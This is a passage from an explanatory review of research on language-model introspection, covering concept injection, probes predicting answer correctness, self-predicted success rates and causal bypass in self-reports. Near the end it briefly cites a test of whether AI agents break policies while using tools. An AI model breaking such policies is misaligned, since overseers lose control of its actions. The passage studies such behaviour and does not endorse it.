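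Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input embeddings, the vectors that stand for the tokens before the network has processed them. For directions that capture the main variation among the activations, the classifier was at least as accurate as Llama. They also built a direction with no obvious meaning by randomly shuffling the moral labels used to find it. On this direction, Llama's accuracy fell close to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

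Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting information. A model might have learned that the capital of France is Paris but be given a prompt that supports Rome. The experimenters measured how strongly the model's layers favoured each answer, sorted these strengths into three groups, and had the model predict the group from examples. Singh and colleagues' classifiers received only the embeddings of two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome" or "France" and "Rome".

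| Model | Strength of known answer: model | Classifiers | Strength of prompt's answer: model | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46% | 49–50% | 54% | 55–57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 55–57% | 42% | 48–50% |

The classifiers show that the tasks can be done without access to later activations, but they don't show that the models did them that way. The shuffled labels are better evidence, but the task is odd. A person can know that they are hungry without being able to report an arbitrary combination of signals from their brain. Token probabilities are a more reasonable thing to ask a model to report, because they have a clear meaning and the network computes them in its ordinary operation. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is insufficient evidence for introspection, not that models lack it.

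Even direct access to activations may add little to what a transcript shows. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were called `max` and `min`, but in only one of 30 when they were called `a` and `b`. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools for interpreting the model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. The tools may have missed useful information, since they almost never described what caused a behaviour.

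### Which answers will be right

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations contain information about its success that another model's activations don't. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B would each answer correctly. For each model, one probe used that model's own activations, and others used the activations of different models processing the same question.

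On the full sets of questions, a model's own vectors had no consistent advantage over other models' vectors in predicting its success. Only Gemma's did better on factual questions, with an AUROC about 0.02 higher. But Gemma's vectors were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' success, so they may just represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage in using a model's own vectors to predict its success. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so signs that one would succeed were also good evidence about the other. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Each model's own vectors now had an advantage on factual questions, but still had none on mathematical ones.

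The published differences can also be used to estimate the underlying AUROCs to within about 0.03. These AUROCs are averages over the network's layers for two sets of factual questions, from a version of the test that included a fourth, larger model as a possible outside source.

| Model | TriviaQA, best outside vectors | TriviaQA, own vectors | HotpotQA, best outside vectors | HotpotQA, own vectors |
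|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

All six differences are statistically significant, but the models' own vectors are barely better than guessing on these questions. The researchers' choice of questions also handicaps the outside probes. During training, signs that Gemma will succeed help to predict Llama's success. On questions where the two models disagree, Llama fails whenever Gemma succeeds, so the same signs lead to wrong predictions. The advantage is therefore evidence that the vectors contain some information specific to each model, but its size here is a poor guide to its size on ordinary questions, where it was close to zero.

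The contrast between subjects still makes sense, because whether a model has memorised a fact depends on its training, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on the problem itself. In line with this, the factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew towards the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues didn't test programming, which needs both remembered details, such as the name of a library function, and reasoning about a problem's structure. They also trained probes rather than asking the models for estimates, so a model might be unable to report even the small amount of private information they found.

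### Artificial disturbances

An experimenter can rule out clues in the text by changing a model's activations and leaving the text alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) calls this method concept injection. Lindsey recorded a vector for a word such as "bread", added it to the activations of a Claude model, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The publicly released Claude models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

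Another of Lindsey's tests comes closer to ordinary token probabilities. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" at positions before the reply, Claude more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting it after the reply didn't have this effect. Claude's judgement of whether it would have said a word therefore depended partly on earlier activations, as an accurate report of a past token probability would have to. But Claude only had to answer yes or no about a very unlikely word, so the test doesn't show that it could distinguish a probability of 30% from 60%.

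To notice an injection, a model may only need to detect that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told a model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations weren't changed. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported injections in these trials too. When they could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and no manipulation, they couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that a large Qwen model often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

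An injection can also leave a trace that is very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector four times as large as a typical activation while the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 read one of nine sentences. Early in the model's training, a linear probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of pre-training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even before training, when the weights were random, the same kind of probe was right 37.2% of the time.

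So a model can learn to report a large disturbance without being able to inspect its activations in general. A token probability is part of the network's normal activity, and a probability of 45% is no more unusual than one of 60%. A model's ability to detect injections is therefore little evidence that it can report its token probabilities.

### What counts as introspection

Some of the disagreement is about what the word "introspection" means. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and to draw its information from inside the network rather than from the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before or while it reports it. Singh and colleagues require what they call second-order computation, which is similar to this last condition. They compare it to a program that can obtain a description of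 its own values, not just use them. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is too long would be accurate and causally linked to the state, but they wouldn't call it introspection.

The table applies four definitions to two cases. Some of the entries follow from a definition and are not the researchers' own verdicts.

| Definition | Inferring temperature from one's own text | Predicting a reply by internal simulation |
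|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes, when accurate | Yes, when accurate |
| Song and colleagues | No | Only if the outsider can't run the model |
| Lindsey | No | Unclear, since the model may not represent its own state |
| Singh and colleagues | No | No, because simulation is not second-order |

Requiring second-order computation seems too strict for reports of probabilities. A thermometer doesn't represent the fact that it is measuring temperature, yet its readings depend on the temperature and are useful. Singh and colleagues could accept this and say that a thermometer doesn't introspect. Their condition matters for claims about self-awareness, but a probability report can be useful without meeting it.

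The causal condition, that a report must depend on the model's internal state, is harder to dismiss and is separate from the comparison with outsiders. Kumaran and colleagues showed that changing Gemma's vectors before it rated its confidence changed the rating, so the rating depended on an internal state. Another model could still rate the same answers just as accurately. A model could also be more accurate than every outsider because it had memorised more about its usual behaviour, without using its present state.

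### When the source of an estimate matters

A user who only needs to decide whether to trust a model with familiar tasks can ignore most of this argument. If the model's estimates are calibrated and rank tasks well by how likely it is to succeed, it doesn't matter whether they come from access to its own workings or from an accurate judgment of which tasks are hard. The user should still check whether another source gives better estimates.

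*Strangers to Themselves* suggests that an accurate report often does show access to the model's own workings. The study asked 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict their own success rates in different academic subjects after seeing the exact questions. It compared these predictions with several alternatives.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's actual success |
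|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.43 |
| The model's prediction about capable AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' actual results | 0.83 |

Averaging removes some of the noise in individual predictions, so the last two rows have an advantage. But a user can average predictions too, and other models' results are often already available. Mostly the same subjects are also hard for different models. On a test of whether agents break policies while using tools, models differed much more, and other models' behaviour did not help predict a given model's behaviour (a correlation of −0.09). The model's predictions about itself were hardly better, at 0.11.

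Where an estimate comes from matters more when conditions change. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report internal quantities such as the activation of a single neuron. If a neuron is usually active in legal text, a model can learn to report a high value whenever it reads about contracts, without using the neuron's actual value. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass and tested for it by overwriting the neuron's value while keeping the text the same. The reports had followed the natural values closely, but for neurons in late layers they mostly failed to follow the overwritten ones.

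The researchers then overwrote values during training as well, and rewarded the model for reporting the new value. This fixed most of the problem. It also made reports of values that hadn't been overwritten more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, especially where ordinary training had done worst, such as Bengali web pages. The benefit didn't extend to neurons or layers that the model hadn't trained on. Geiping's similar test with forced router choices suggests that those reports depended partly on the router. A matching test for token probabilities would change the model's probability for "are" from 60% to 30% without changing the text, and check whether the reported number changed to match.

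A record of past accuracy is therefore enough reason to trust a model's estimates only while the tasks and the model stay much the same. After an update, an estimate based on how hard tasks generally are may still rank them well, but it won't reflect what the update changed. An estimate that depends on the current network could reflect the change, as GPT-4o's predictions partly did after its extra training. Without evidence of that dependence, the user has to check the estimates' accuracy again after an update.

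The distinction also matters to someone who wants to know whether a particular run is going wrong, which an estimate of the task's difficulty can't show. If the mistake is visible in the transcript, another model could find it too, and a user might prefer a stronger model's opinion to the agent's. The agent's estimate is worth more than the stronger model's only if it contains information that the transcript doesn't.
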